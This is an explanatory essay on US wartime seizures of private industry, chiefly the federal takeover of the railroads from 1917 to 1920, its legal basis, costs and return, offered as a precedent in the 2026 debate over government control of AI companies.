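# Wartime and emergency seizures of private industry as precedents for AI

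## What a government seizure is and where the power came from

In a government seizure, the state takes possession of a private business and gains the right to direct it, usually temporarily and without becoming its owner. Between 1917 and 1952, the United States seized railroads, telephone companies, coal mines, factories and steel mills, mostly in wartime. Britain and other democracies made similar seizures.

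The railroads are the best-known American case. At noon on December 28, 1917, almost nine months after the country entered the First World War, the federal government took possession of nearly every railroad in the continental United States, along with terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators and warehouses. President Woodrow Wilson (1917) had signed the proclamation two days earlier. He put the secretary of the treasury, William G. McAdoo, in charge as director general, but the companies' boards, officers and employees went on running the trains in the companies' own names until McAdoo ordered otherwise. Shareholders could still collect their regular dividends, and the owners kept their right to payment for the use of their property. Wilson said in the accompanying statement, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), that every other great government in the war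 had already done something similar.

People are citing past seizures again because state control of AI companies became a real political possibility in 2026. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production priorities, against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In June President Trump talked of government stakes in the leading AI companies, and Alex Karp of the software firm Palantir told his peers to expect nationalization, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. By November Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, was asking what Washington would owe for the two shares that will control the company. People in this debate use the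 old cases mainly to show that the government can take over private companies. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) goes back to a Civil War railroad law, while the newsletter writer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, compares AI labs with steel mills and finds that the comparison holds only in part. How much the cases prove depends on what the government did in each one, and the word "nationalization" is too broad to describe that.

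### The ladder of control

Government control of a firm comes in degrees. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that starts with measures such as licensing and priority access. Four levels of control are enough to describe the wartime cases. A hypothetical factory in Ohio makes 1,000 water pumps a month and sells them to farms and towns for $100 each. War breaks out, and the navy needs pumps for its ships.

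The mildest step is a priority order, which legally requires a company to fill certain orders before others. If the navy orders 600 pumps a month, farms have to wait for whatever the factory can make after that. The managers are still responsible for working out how to get the work done, and the company bears the extra cost if brass doubles in price after they have settled terms with the navy.

In a requisition, the government compels an owner to hand over particular goods, equipment or premises and pays for them. If the navy requisitions pumps that a company had set aside for a customer, the company gets the money and the customer has to look elsewhere. Legislators have tended to limit this power. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska explained in *Alpirn v. Huffman* (1943) that, under the American requisition law of the Second World War, the president first had to determine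 that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms.

A seizure covers the whole factory. Once an officer delivers the order, the government can decide what the factory makes, whom it employs and what it pays them. It can use that authority to send in army engineers, or it can appoint the company's president as its own manager and tell him to carry on as before. The second arrangement is a token seizure, in which little changes beyond the factory's legal status.

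In a nationalization, the government takes ownership of the factory as well as control. It normally pays the owners what the factory is worth and sets no date for returning it.

| Step | Title | Managers | Profits | Risk of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Requisition of goods | Government, for the goods it takes | Company | Company, including the price of the goods | Company, except on the goods it hands over |
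| Seizure | Company | Government, often through the old managers | Government, unless the two sides agree otherwise; the company receives payment for the use | Government, unless the two sides agree otherwise |
| Nationalization | Government | Government's appointees | Government | Government |

Some writers use "nationalization" more broadly. *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* counts any clear shift in ownership or control, so it includes the railroads in 1917 even though the companies still owned them. Hanna, who is open about a general sympathy for public ownership, concedes that the lines blur. The narrower meaning has a large advantage because most American takeovers stopped at seizure, and the disputes over returning the property are hard to follow without remembering that the owners still held title.

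Government shareholdings that a company agrees to do not fit on the ladder. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, contrasts President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which their owners opposed, with the Trump administration's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Intel agreed to. Harrell acknowledges that some firms may be consenting under duress. The federal government held such stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

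### Why possession without title costs money

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. For goods, the amount is fairly easy to determine. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923), a case about requisitioned coal, the Supreme Court held that just compensation is the market price at the time and place of the taking, where such a price exists. It also held that judges must set the amount. If pumps sell for $100 in Ohio when the navy takes them there, it owes $100 apiece, even if it offered $80.

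A seized factory is a harder case because the company still owns it, but the government has taken its use. An owner who cannot decide what to make or whom to sell it to has temporarily lost most of what makes ownership useful, so the government owes something like rent. The government also takes on the business's gains and losses in the owner's place.

The leading case concerns a modest coal mine owned by the Pewee Coal Company. The government took possession of it on May 1, 1943, to head off a nationwide miners' strike, and kept it until October 12. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, Judge Whitaker (1950) recorded that the government appointed the company's own president as operating manager and told him to keep running the mine. The seizure was almost entirely token, but Pewee sued for its whole operating loss over those months, $36,128.96.

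The government lost in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1951. The Court reasoned that by taking possession of the mine, the government had become its proprietor, with the benefits and liabilities of that role. The result did not depend on whether the mine would have lost even more under private control. In an earlier case, the miners' union had argued that the government's role in the seized mines was mostly fictional. The Court had rejected that argument and treated the mines as government facilities as fully as if the government held title, which made it hard to take the opposite position against the owner in *Pewee*.

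But the Court upheld an award of only $2,241.26, about 6 percent of Pewee's loss. This covered the part that the lower court had traced to the government's operation of the mine, and Pewee bore the rest.

Firms can end up much worse off when the government restricts their business without taking possession of it. In 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that steered American industry during the war, ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating to free their workers and equipment for war work. It did not occupy the mines or use their machinery. The owners sued for compensation and lost, even though the order had shut the mines down completely. This gives governments that want to limit spending a reason to prefer orders to seizures.

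### From the Civil War to the two laws of 1916

On January 31, 1862, nine months into the Civil War, the U.S. Congress enacted the Railways and Telegraph Act. It authorized President Lincoln to take possession of any or all of the country's railroad and telegraph lines whenever "in his judgment the public safety may require it". Lincoln could also place the companies' officers and employees under military control, subject to the Articles of War. In districts under rebellion, anyone who interfered with the lines or damaged them faced a court-martial and possibly death.

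Congress also provided for compensation. Three commissioners, confirmed by the Senate and paid eight dollars a day, would assess what the government owed each company and submit their award to Congress. The final section allowed the government to operate the lines only as long as necessary to suppress the rebellion. The Headquarters of the Army printed this limit for the troops that February in *General Orders, No. 10*.

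Lincoln used the act within a month, partly for censorship. In an executive order dated February 25, *Taking into Military Possession all Telegraph Lines in the United States*, he forbade unauthorized telegrams about military operations and penalized newspapers that published military news without approval. An order of May 25, which Civil War Notebook's *Seizure of Railroads* (2012) transcribes from an Iowa newspaper, took military possession of every railroad in the United States. It required the companies and their staff to be ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business", but left the companies in place to await instructions. The War Department went further with captured Confederate railroads, which, as Hanna describes, it merged into its own system, the United States Military Railroads.

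The 1862 powers ended with the rebellion. Congress granted new ones in 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War, this time split between two laws.

The power to seize the railroads came from a single sentence in the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916, between $30,000 for a bridge near Fort Riley, Kansas, and the purchase of horses for the National Guard (U.S. Congress, 1916). The sentence let the president, in time of war and through the secretary of war, take possession of any transportation system and use it to move troops and war material, or for any other emergency purpose that was "needful or desirable". Congress left out nearly everything it had written into the law of 1862. It provided no way of setting compensation, no rules for the staff and no end date beyond the words "in time of war".

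Wilson based his December 1917 proclamation on that sentence. The Fifth Amendment still applied, so he promised the owners payment and asked Congress to guarantee it. Congress did so a few months later in the *Railway Administration Act* (1918), which expressly called each railroad's yearly sum just compensation.

In section 120 of the National Defense Act of June 3, 1916, the U.S. Congress (1916) made seizure of a factory the penalty for defying a priority order. In war, or when war was imminent, the president could order from any firm whatever it usually made or was capable of making, and the firm had to put that order ahead of all its existing contracts. If an owner refused the work, refused to give it preference, or refused the price that the secretary of war thought reasonable, the government could seize the plant at once and run it through the army's Ordnance Department. Refusal was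 also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The law also covered firms that had never made weapons, if the secretary judged that they could readily convert, and it required the secretary to draw up lists of such firms in advance. Payment, whether for the goods or as rent for the plant, had to be "fair and just".

So the Ohio pump maker could dispute the payment with the Navy, but it had to deliver in the meantime. A tobacco company that filled a compulsory Navy order later sued for more than the Navy had allowed, and won. The judges saw its acceptance as obedience to a command, which made the order a taking and entitled the company to full compensation. Judges also read the power broadly. In a 1931 case involving the International Paper Company, the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 120 had authorized the government to requisition all the electricity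 a power company could generate from its canal, even though this deprived another business of water it had leased.

Section 120 dealt with owners who refused, but it gave no clear authority to seize a plant whose owner was willing and whose workers had walked out. Many of the later seizures arose from strikes like the one the government feared in the coalfields in 1943. The power still outlived both world wars, and *10 USC 2538*, under an older numbering of the U.S. Code, contains it in much the same terms.

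Congress sometimes spelled out the terms of a seizure in detail. A provision on licensed power projects (U.S. Code, 2015) allows the government to take possession of a project when the safety of the United States requires it and manage it for as long as the president thinks necessary. The government must then return the project to whoever is entitled to it and pay fair compensation for the use. The provision covers the four questions worth asking about every takeover from 1917 onward: what justified it, who ran the business, who paid, and how it ended. Who ran the business can be hard to establish, because the same manager often stayed in charge of a mine after the government seized it, as at Pewee.

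## The federal takeover of the railroads, 1917–1918

The government took over the railroads only after their managers had tried to run them as a single system. In April 1917, soon after the United States declared war on Germany, railroad executives met in Washington and set up the Railroads' War Board, a committee of five under Fairfax Harrison, president of the Southern Railway. The board could ask a railroad to give up engines or traffic for the common good, but it could not force the railroad to comply or compensate it for its losses. By the end of December, loaded cars were blocking the eastern lines.

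### Why voluntary coordination failed

The railroads entered the war short of money and equipment. Some 2,905 companies owned or controlled about 397,000 miles of track, though only 185 of them ran major systems, according to McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918). Since 1906 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, had had the power to cap their rates, and it let rates rise more slowly than prices. By late 1915 a sixth of the country's track belonged to bankrupt companies. Then Allied war orders flooded American factories. In 1916 the railroads' freight ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) rose 32 percent but their revenue rose only 17 percent, according to the magazine *Financial History*, and by the end of the year they were short more than 114,000 cars.

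Labor costs were rising too. In the second half of 1916 the railroad unions threatened a national strike for a shorter day. Wilson averted it by getting Congress to pass the Adamson Act, which made eight hours the standard working day. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1917. The companies had to pay the higher wages but still needed the commission's approval to charge shippers more.

The congestion began at the ports. Most war freight was bound for a few harbors on the North Atlantic, and factories sent it when it was ready, whether or not a ship was waiting. Full cars piled up at the piers. Crews emptied some onto the ground and later had to reload the goods. Coal mines and farms could not use the cars that were storing freight. Government contractors made this worse by ordering materials long before they could unload them. At one point the Hog Island shipyard had over 5,000 more carloads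 of piling on the way than it could accept. The government had also withdrawn coastal ships for service overseas, so cargo that normally went by sea, including much of New England's coal, moved onto the same crowded rail lines.

Officials tried to get urgent freight through by giving it priority, but nobody ranked the priorities of different departments, or even those within a single department. McAdoo recalled that an energetic officer in charge of one class of material could get it moved ahead of more important goods. As more freight received priority, that status became less useful to yardmasters deciding which car to move first.

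The War Board had some success. It moved 107 locomotives from western and southern railroads to the East. On the Great Lakes, railroads, coal producers and shipping lines put coal traffic under joint private management. In the 1917 season, this arrangement loaded 479,058 carloads onto ships with an average delay of 2.3 days.

The board could not solve the problem of earnings. If the quickest route for a trainload of shells belonged to a competitor, the railroad that gave up the traffic also gave up the revenue. In his statement on the takeover, Wilson said that several railroads had already lost money by following the board's orders, and that the board had no authority to compensate them. The companies could not settle the matter by sharing their earnings, because federal law had banned such pooling since 1887. The antitrust law of 1890 also made other joint arrangements risky.

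McAdoo called the winter that set in that December the most severe in railroad history. The railroads had no spare locomotives, so they had kept running ones that needed an overhaul, and these broke down in the cold. McAdoo put the backlog at the start of federal control at about 180,000 loaded cars above normal on the eastern lines. His annual report, released the following January, itemizes about 148,000 delayed carloads, some in the Northeast and the rest held at the gateways leading to it. Either backlog was too large for the railroads to clear through voluntary cooperation. The Interstate Commerce Commission also recommended federal control in December.

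### The proclamation and McAdoo's organization

In his proclamation of December 26, 1917, Wilson cited the declarations of war against Germany and Austria-Hungary and the 1916 law on seizing transportation systems. The text appears in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919). Wilson excluded street railways and the electric lines between towns from the takeover. He made McAdoo's orders override those of the Interstate Commerce Commission and the state commissions, and he barred creditors from seizing railroad property without McAdoo's written consent.

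Wilson also had a financial reason for choosing McAdoo, his son-in-law and secretary of the treasury. The railroads needed to borrow heavily in the same markets where the government was selling war bonds, and he wanted one person to direct both.

In his first general order, McAdoo told the railroads to operate as one national system. They were to use every terminal, locomotive and car regardless of who owned it, and to ignore a shipper's choice of route when another was faster. In January he divided the country into three regions and put a serving railroad president in charge of each: A. H. Smith of the New York Central in the East, C. H. Markham of the Illinois Central in the South, and R. H. Aishton of the Chicago & North Western in the West. By summer there were seven regions. The regional directors oversaw district directors, who oversaw federal managers, each of whom ran a large railroad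 or a group of smaller ones. Terminal managers controlled the facilities of all the lines at the main junctions and ports.

Nearly all of McAdoo's managers came from the railroads, but he made them resign as officers and directors of their companies, quoting the proverb that "no man can serve two masters". Executives who stayed with the companies could look after the shareholders' interests but had no say in running trains. The government therefore had real control of the railroads, unlike in the token seizure at Pewee.

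McAdoo claimed that the change had cut officers earning $5,000 or more by 400, from 2,325 to 1,925. His table lists another 136 such officers in Washington and the regional offices, so the real reduction was 264. The yearly salary saving of $4.6 million takes those offices into account.

Unified control let railroads share facilities they had kept from competitors. Baltimore & Ohio passenger trains began using the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in Manhattan, so their passengers no longer had to cross the Hudson by ferry. When ice blocked New York Harbor, coal for Long Island went through the Pennsylvania's passenger tunnels, a use the company's franchise would have forbidden under private operation. In Nevada, two separately owned single-track lines ran as one double-track line for 185 miles. Repair shops accepted locomotives from any railroad, and 2,065 engines had heavy repairs in another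 company's shop during the year.

To relieve the blocked terminals, the Administration stopped railroads from loading many kinds of freight for congested areas until the shipper had a permit. It granted a permit only if the shipper could show that someone would unload the goods on arrival. A committee on exports held freight inland until a ship was available. McAdoo also raised the charges for keeping a car too long. His first scale, which he soon replaced, allowed two free days for loading or unloading, then charged $3 for the first extra day, rising to $10 a day from the eighth.

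From April 1918, the Railroad Administration and the Fuel Administration, the wartime agency for coal, assigned each bituminous coal district east of the Rockies a territory in which it could sell. A mine needed a permit to ship outside its district's territory. This ended many long hauls past other mines that could have supplied the same customer.

Standardizing equipment was expected to help the railroads more in later years than in 1918. American railroads reportedly owned 2,023 styles of freight car, and a car that broke down far from home often had to wait for parts. The Administration chose 12 standard types of freight car and six of locomotive, each in two weights, and ordered 100,000 cars and 1,430 locomotives. The car order was small relative to a national fleet of about 2.4 million, and McAdoo did not expect the first cars until September 1918. One builder made 163 standard locomotives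 in five weeks, up from 101 individually designed ones in an earlier five-week period, but McAdoo warned against expecting such a gain regularly.

### The wage and rate orders

On May 25, 1918, McAdoo raised wages and rates. His wage order, General Order No. 27, followed most of the recommendations of a commission under Interior Secretary Franklin K. Lane. It raised the pay of employees who earned less than $250 a month, by 43 percent for the lowest paid and by progressively smaller percentages for those who earned more. The percentages applied to wages as of December 1915, so a worker who had received a raise since then got only the difference. McAdoo departed from the commission by recognizing the basic eight-hour day. He also ordered equal pay for women and for Black employees doing the same work as white men, which he acknowledged had not been the general practice.

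In one example that the United States Railroad Administration gave its paymasters, a machinist had earned 35 cents an hour in December 1915 and 44 cents by the end of 1917. The May order raised his pay to a new minimum of 55 cents. That summer, a supplementary order for about 500,000 shop workers set a minimum of 68 cents for most experienced mechanics. If the machinist had four years in the trade, this raised his hourly pay to 55 percent above its level at the end of 1917.

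General Order No. 28 raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent and commuter fares by 10 percent, and set a minimum passenger fare of three cents a mile. McAdoo could raise rates by order, whereas the companies had needed the commission's permission. He expected the new revenue roughly to cover the higher costs, though he called this "more or less conjectural". The wage increases were retroactive to January 1, but the new fares began on June 10 and the new freight rates on June 25. The government therefore owed higher wages for nearly half a year without the higher rates, which added to the deficit it had run up by the time it returned the railroads in 1920.

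### The Federal Control Act and the standard return

The guarantee Wilson had requested for the owners became law on March 21, 1918, in the Federal Control Act, also known as the Railway Administration Act. The act authorized the president to promise each railroad a yearly payment, known as the standard return, of up to its average annual operating income for the three years ending June 30, 1917 (U.S. Congress, 1918). Operating income is a railroad's revenue minus operating expenses and ordinary taxes, before interest and dividends are paid.

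Suppose a railroad had operating income of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in the three years. Its standard return is the average, $10 million. The table shows two possible years under federal control, in millions of dollars.

| | Costs rise faster than rates | Traffic booms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 55 | 62 |
| Operating expenses and ordinary taxes | 49 | 49 |
| Operating income | 6 | 13 |
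| Standard return paid to the company | 10 | 10 |
| Government's gain or loss | −4 | +3 |

The company's income is the same in both years. The government makes up the missing $4 million in the bad year, if necessary from a $500 million revolving fund that Congress provided, and keeps the extra $3 million in the good year.

The guarantee matters even more to shareholders once bond interest is deducted. If the railroad owes $6 million a year in bond interest, an operating income of $6 million under private management would leave shareholders nothing. The standard return would leave $4 million for dividends, the company's own expenses and the special war taxes, which the act required the company itself to pay.

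The owners still carried some risks. The standard return was a fixed number of dollars, so inflation reduced its value. The government could order a new yard or more cars for a railroad and charge the company the cost with interest, although the company then received an additional return on approved improvements. Companies also needed the president's approval to pay dividends above their regular prewar rate.

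Congress allowed a railroad that refused the government's terms to receive up to 90 percent of its estimated compensation while it took the case to a board of three referees and then, if necessary, to the Court of Claims. The government had to return each property in substantially the condition in which it had taken it. Federal control could last no longer than 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. Congress also declared that the act was an emergency measure and did not prejudge the future ownership of the railroads.

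The act left the railroads subject to existing law except where that law conflicted with the act or the president's orders. Antitrust cases already in court continued, though the government could ask judges to delay enforcement. Financial History (2024) describes the act as suspending all antitrust and antipooling laws, which is broader than the act's text. In practice, though, the ban on pooling mattered much less once the earnings of every line belonged to the government.

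These terms largely explain why the owners hardly resisted. The three base years included the wartime boom of 1916, when operating income rose by 23 percent, so the government was offering to keep the railroads' income at the level of a fairly prosperous period for as long as it kept control. Railroad executives faced higher wages, worn-out engines and a regulator slow to raise rates, so they had little reason to prefer their chances in the market. The War Board itself supported the takeover.

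The government also lent the railroads money when private credit was hard to get, advancing them $203.7 million by the end of July 1918. Almost $44 million went to the New York, New Haven & Hartford to repay debts falling due, and the much stronger New York Central and Pennsylvania took $40 million and $30.5 million. The companies did bargain over the details. In September their lawyers were still negotiating the standard contract with McAdoo's lawyers, more than eight months after he had begun running their trains.

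### What changed in 1918

Nearly all the figures for 1918 come from McAdoo's organization, which had an interest in showing success, but they show that the blockade ended. The Administration had cleared nearly all the delayed freight by May 1, and in September McAdoo reported no excess of loaded cars on the eastern lines. In early December there were no general embargoes, which are orders to stop accepting freight for a particular place.

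The clearest success was moving food to the Allies. The program called for about 1.16 million tons a month, but only 750,000 tons had moved in January, and February was on course for 500,000. The Administration took empty boxcars from all over the East and South, regardless of which railroad owned them, and sent them to the grain states of the West. By March 15 the Allies' ships were full, and another 6,318 carloads were waiting at the ports. The War Board would have had to persuade dozens of companies to send away cars they could have filled with paying freight at home.

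Traffic rose too, as McAdoo showed by comparing April 1918 with April 1917.

| Measure | April 1917 | April 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight ton-miles | 31.5 billion | 34.3 billion | +8.9% |
| Freight cars in service | 2,271,359 | 2,387,670 | +5.1% |
| Tons per train | 651 | 696 | +6.9% |
| Tons per loaded car | 25.7 | 29.4 | +14.4% |

The increase in ton-miles is weak evidence that federal control worked, since ton-miles had also risen 32 percent in 1916 under private management. The coal figures are weak evidence for the same reason. The railroads moved roughly 740,000 more carloads of bituminous coal in the first ten months of 1918 than in the same months of 1917, despite a disastrous January, but output had also risen by about 12 percent in 1917 under private operation.

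The heavier loading of cars is more persuasive. Competing railroads had let shippers send half-empty cars to win their business, and that motive disappeared when the government became the only operator. If the average haul stayed the same length, the figures for April mean the railroads carried 9 percent more freight with about 5 percent fewer loaded cars.

Other improvements had mixed causes. The winter weather eased in March, which would have helped whoever ran the railroads. McAdoo credited better coordination between repair shops for a 21 percent increase in the number of locomotives repaired each week. But the shop unions had agreed to waive their limits on working hours for the duration of the war, and hours in the shops rose by about 20 percent, which could explain almost all of the increase.

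Part of the gain in freight came from cutting passenger service. The Administration eliminated trains that would have run a total of about 67 million miles a year, many of which duplicated a competitor's train leaving at the same hour. The remaining trains had to carry troops as well as civilians. McAdoo conceded that some complaints of overcrowding were justified and asked civilians to stay at home.

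The railroads' performance in the Second World War counts against the case for government operation. Railway Age's review of *The Great Railroad War* argues that American railroads moved more people and supplies in that war than in the First, with less congestion on the tracks and at the ports. The reviewer spent 40 years in railroad public relations, but the point is serious because private managers ran the railroads for nearly all of the second war. They and the government also had the experience of 1917 to learn from. McAdoo himself concluded that the main bottleneck had been unloading at the destination, rather than the capacity of the lines. The permits addressed that problem, and a government can require permits without seizing a railroad. Sending one company's cars and traffic to another was harder without a seizure, because somebody had to make up the lost earnings.

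## What federal railroad control cost and how it ended, 1919–1920

The government had promised each railroad company a yearly rent, called the standard return, based on its past operating income. The railroads as a whole did not earn enough to cover this rent in either 1918 or 1919, and making up the shortfall cost the Treasury about $1.1 billion over 26 months of federal control. The government returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, and paid roughly another half billion dollars for the six months that followed.

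### The accounts

According to *Railroads and Government* (1922), by the Princeton economist Dixon, railroad earnings fell short of the standard return by just over $200 million in 1918 and nearly $400 million in 1919. Of 203 railroads, 76 earned more than their standard return in 1918 and 44 did in 1919. In February 1920, the last month of federal control, operating expenses were almost 98% of revenue.

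Walker D. Hines, who had succeeded McAdoo as director general, gave a House subcommittee an estimate of the whole loss in April 1920.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating shortfall of the large railroads | 678 |
| Other railroads, sleeping and refrigerator cars, steamships | 43 |
| Express company | 38 |
| Inland waterways | 2 |
| Replacing materials and supplies taken over in 1918 | 85 |
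| Net interest and other debt adjustments | 40 |
| The Railroad Administration's own expenses | 14 |
| Total | 900 |

In May 1921 James C. Davis, the director general who was winding up the accounts, raised Hines's total to over $1.2 billion, adding items such as compensation for short lines, damage from a Minnesota forest fire and an allowance for neglected maintenance. In a later report to President Coolidge, which Time summarized, Davis put the operating loss at $1,123.5 million and the cost of the six-month guarantee that followed at $536 million.

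These figures exclude the money the government advanced for new track, cars and locomotives, because the companies had to repay it. Dixon estimated in 1921 that the railroads still owed, or would soon owe, about $940 million.

### Waste or war prices

Critics blamed the loss on waste, politics and padded payrolls. Hines blamed wartime costs and the slump after the armistice, and argued that holding rates down had served the public better than raising them.

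The wage increases alone were large enough to produce a loss of this size. They were adding an estimated $965 million a year to operating expenses by the time the last order took effect, $784 million of it from increases that began in 1918. Materials also cost more. Wholesale prices in 1919 averaged 112 percent above their 1913 level, while the railroads' average receipts for moving a ton one mile had risen only 35 percent.

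Part of the loss arose because the 1918 wage increases took effect nearly six months before the rate increases. Hines said that if the higher rates had also started in January, the railroads would have covered the standard return until October 1919. A rough calculation supports his claim for 1918. The railroads had been earning about 0.7 cents per ton-mile, and they carried 34.3 billion ton-miles in April 1918. A 25 percent rate increase on that traffic would have raised about $61 million a month, or some $350 million by late June. Even after a generous deduction for the January blockade, that is more than the year's shortfall.

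The delay cannot explain 1919, when the higher rates were in force all year. Hines's claim about the first nine months of 1919 therefore seems to depend on a surplus left over from 1918. Freight traffic fell by a tenth in 1919 as business slumped after the armistice and strikes hit the steel mills and coal mines. The Administration kept raising wages but did not increase rates again, so taxpayers were in effect subsidizing everyone who shipped freight. Hines argued that another increase would unsettle business, give sellers an excuse to raise their own prices and make the wage disputes harder to handle. He also preferred to wait and have a single increase when the companies got the railroads back, since they would need more revenue then. Dixon called this last argument ingenious, but thought a bolder policy would have made the handover easier for the companies.

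The figures in Hines's final report do not support the charge that the government kept several hundred thousand unnecessary workers.

| | 1916 | 1918 | 1919 (partly estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,647,097 | 1,820,660 | 1,891,607 |
| Hours worked (billions) | 5.19 | 5.64 | 5.13 |
| Hours per employee per month | 263 | 258 | 226 |
| Freight ton-miles (1916 = 100) | 100 | 111.2 | 100.2 |
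| Passenger-miles (1916 = 100) | 100 | 122.9 | 133.6 |

The number of employees rose 15 percent between 1916 and 1919, but the eight-hour day shortened their hours, so total hours worked fell by about 1 percent. In 1919 the railroads moved as much freight as in 1916 and a third more passenger traffic. But the Administration cut maintenance to a minimum that year, which weakens this defense of federal control, because some of the saving in hours may have been work that it put off.

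The critics had a better case on incentives. The government guaranteed each company the same income however well or badly federal managers ran its lines, and those managers did not have to answer to a board of directors for their expenses. Dixon, who defended much of the Administration's record, believed the guarantee had demoralized management.

Politics also did damage, most clearly in early 1919, when a Senate filibuster killed a $750 million appropriation that the Railroad Administration needed to pay its bills. The Administration put off its creditors, called in loans and gave the railroads $193 million in certificates, which they used as collateral to borrow elsewhere. The War Department helped by paying $100 million of claims without waiting for the vouchers. Congress did not provide the money until July.

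Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, wrote in 1926 that government operation had "demoralized" the railroads, in a passage that Cunningham (1929) quotes in *Transportation*. Hoover added that the country had suffered car shortages for many years before the war. Cunningham himself judged that the government had run the railroads effectively in 1918.

The owners did worse at first. The *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921), held in the Federal Reserve Board's files, put the large railroads' net earnings at $516 million in 1919 and only $62 million in 1920. The memorandum proposed merging the railroads into one federal corporation, so its author had reason to emphasize their financial trouble. The 1920 figure also covers two months of federal control and six of guaranteed income. Still, the drop makes it hard to believe that private managers would have avoided heavy losses in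 1919 without much higher rates.

### Three ways out

Federal control was due to lapse 21 months after a peace treaty took effect. In December 1918, Wilson told Congress that he had no solution of his own, but that restoring the old conditions unchanged would be a disservice. McAdoo, who was about to leave office, then asked Congress to extend federal control to January 1924.

McAdoo's main concern was investment. The Administration had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 before the armistice, which it justified as a military necessity. In a January 1919 interview reprinted in Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he said that this justification no longer applied and that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out a program for the whole system. He and Hines also wanted to test unified operation in peacetime and to keep the railroad question out of the 1920 election.

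The proposal had almost no public support. Shippers and passengers wanted the wartime restrictions lifted. Another five years of guaranteed income would have further weakened the incentive to control costs, and the companies would have gone deeper into debt to the government. Dixon thought they could not have repaid the debt and would have been nationalized. Many people therefore saw the extension as a bid for government ownership, although McAdoo, according to the headline on his interview, foresaw a return to private hands.

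In May 1919 Wilson cabled Congress from Paris that he would return the railroads at the end of the year. By then the wartime organization was dissolving. Experienced executives went back to their companies, the coal zones disappeared, and joint use of terminals began to break down. Hines could not make long-term plans because he would soon give up control of the system.

Glenn E. Plumb, the lawyer for the railroad unions, proposed instead that the government buy the railroads with bonds and lease them to a national corporation with no shareholders. The president would appoint five of its fifteen directors, the operating officials would choose five and the other employees five. Representative Sims of Tennessee introduced a bill for the plan on August 2, according to the news report *Propose Federal Ownership of Railroads*. In *Labor's Plan for Government Ownership and Democracy* (1919), the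 Plumb Plan League claimed the endorsement of two million railroad employees. Most of the union leaders had opposed nationalization before the war, but federal control had brought them higher pay, national rules and many new members.

Under the Plumb Plan, the government and the employees would split any surplus equally, with officials receiving dividends at twice the workers' rate. If the government's half exceeded 5 percent of revenue, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have to cut railroad rates. For example, if the railroads took in $5 billion and had $600 million left after expenses and interest, the government would get $300 million, or 6 percent of revenue, and the Commission would have to cut rates.

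The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) objected that employees would in effect set their own pay and taxpayers would cover the cost. The plan did expose the public to this risk, because boards drawn equally from officials and workers would settle labor disputes, and appeals would go to the directors, ten of whom would come from the same two groups. The officials would have had some reason to resist wage demands, since higher wages would reduce their dividends, but they would also have had to work with the people they refused.

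Congress largely ignored the plan. Nearly every other serious proposal, whether from railroad executives, bondholders or shippers, would have kept the railroads in private hands under stronger regulation. The Interstate Commerce Commission also advised against government ownership. On December 24, 1919, Wilson announced that he would return the railroads on March 1, which left Congress just over two months to settle the terms.

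### The Transportation Act of 1920

Wilson signed the act on February 28. The companies' cars were scattered across the country, their wage bill had grown much larger, and their rates did not cover their costs, so Congress guaranteed their income for another six months. A railroad that accepted was guaranteed half its yearly standard return and had to hand over anything it earned above that. Thirty-nine large railroads declined.

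The guarantee was expensive, and the government was now covering the losses of railroads it no longer ran. A new Railroad Labor Board raised wages by 22 percent in July 1920, but the Commission's large rate increase came only in August, the guarantee's last month. Congress also created a $300 million fund to lend to railroads at 6 percent, and the fund had lent $226 million by August 1921.

For the longer term, Congress told the Commission to set rates that would give the railroads of each region a fair return on the total value of their property. Congress fixed that return at 5.5 percent for the first two years and let the Commission add half a point for improvements. In 1922 the Commission set the return at 5.75 percent. *USRA and Utah Railroads* notes that these percentages were targets, not guarantees. A badly placed or badly run railroad could still lose money.

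Under a regional fair return, rates high enough to support a weak railroad would give a strong competitor a windfall, because the two have to charge the same rates. Congress addressed this with a rule called recapture, which applied to earnings above 6 percent of a railroad's value. A railroad worth $100 million that earned $8 million was $2 million over the limit. It had to put $1 million into its own reserve fund and pay the other $1 million to the Commission, which could lend the money to other railroads or buy equipment to lease to them.

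The railroads as a whole never reached the fair return in the years that followed. Cunningham calculated that they earned 2.9 percent on their investment in 1921 and 5.2 percent in 1926, their best year. He used the companies' book values, which were somewhat higher than the Commission's valuation. Congress had also wanted the Commission to plan how to merge the railroads into a few strong systems. The Commission had not finished its plan by 1929, and no full consolidation could go ahead without it.

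### Settling the claims

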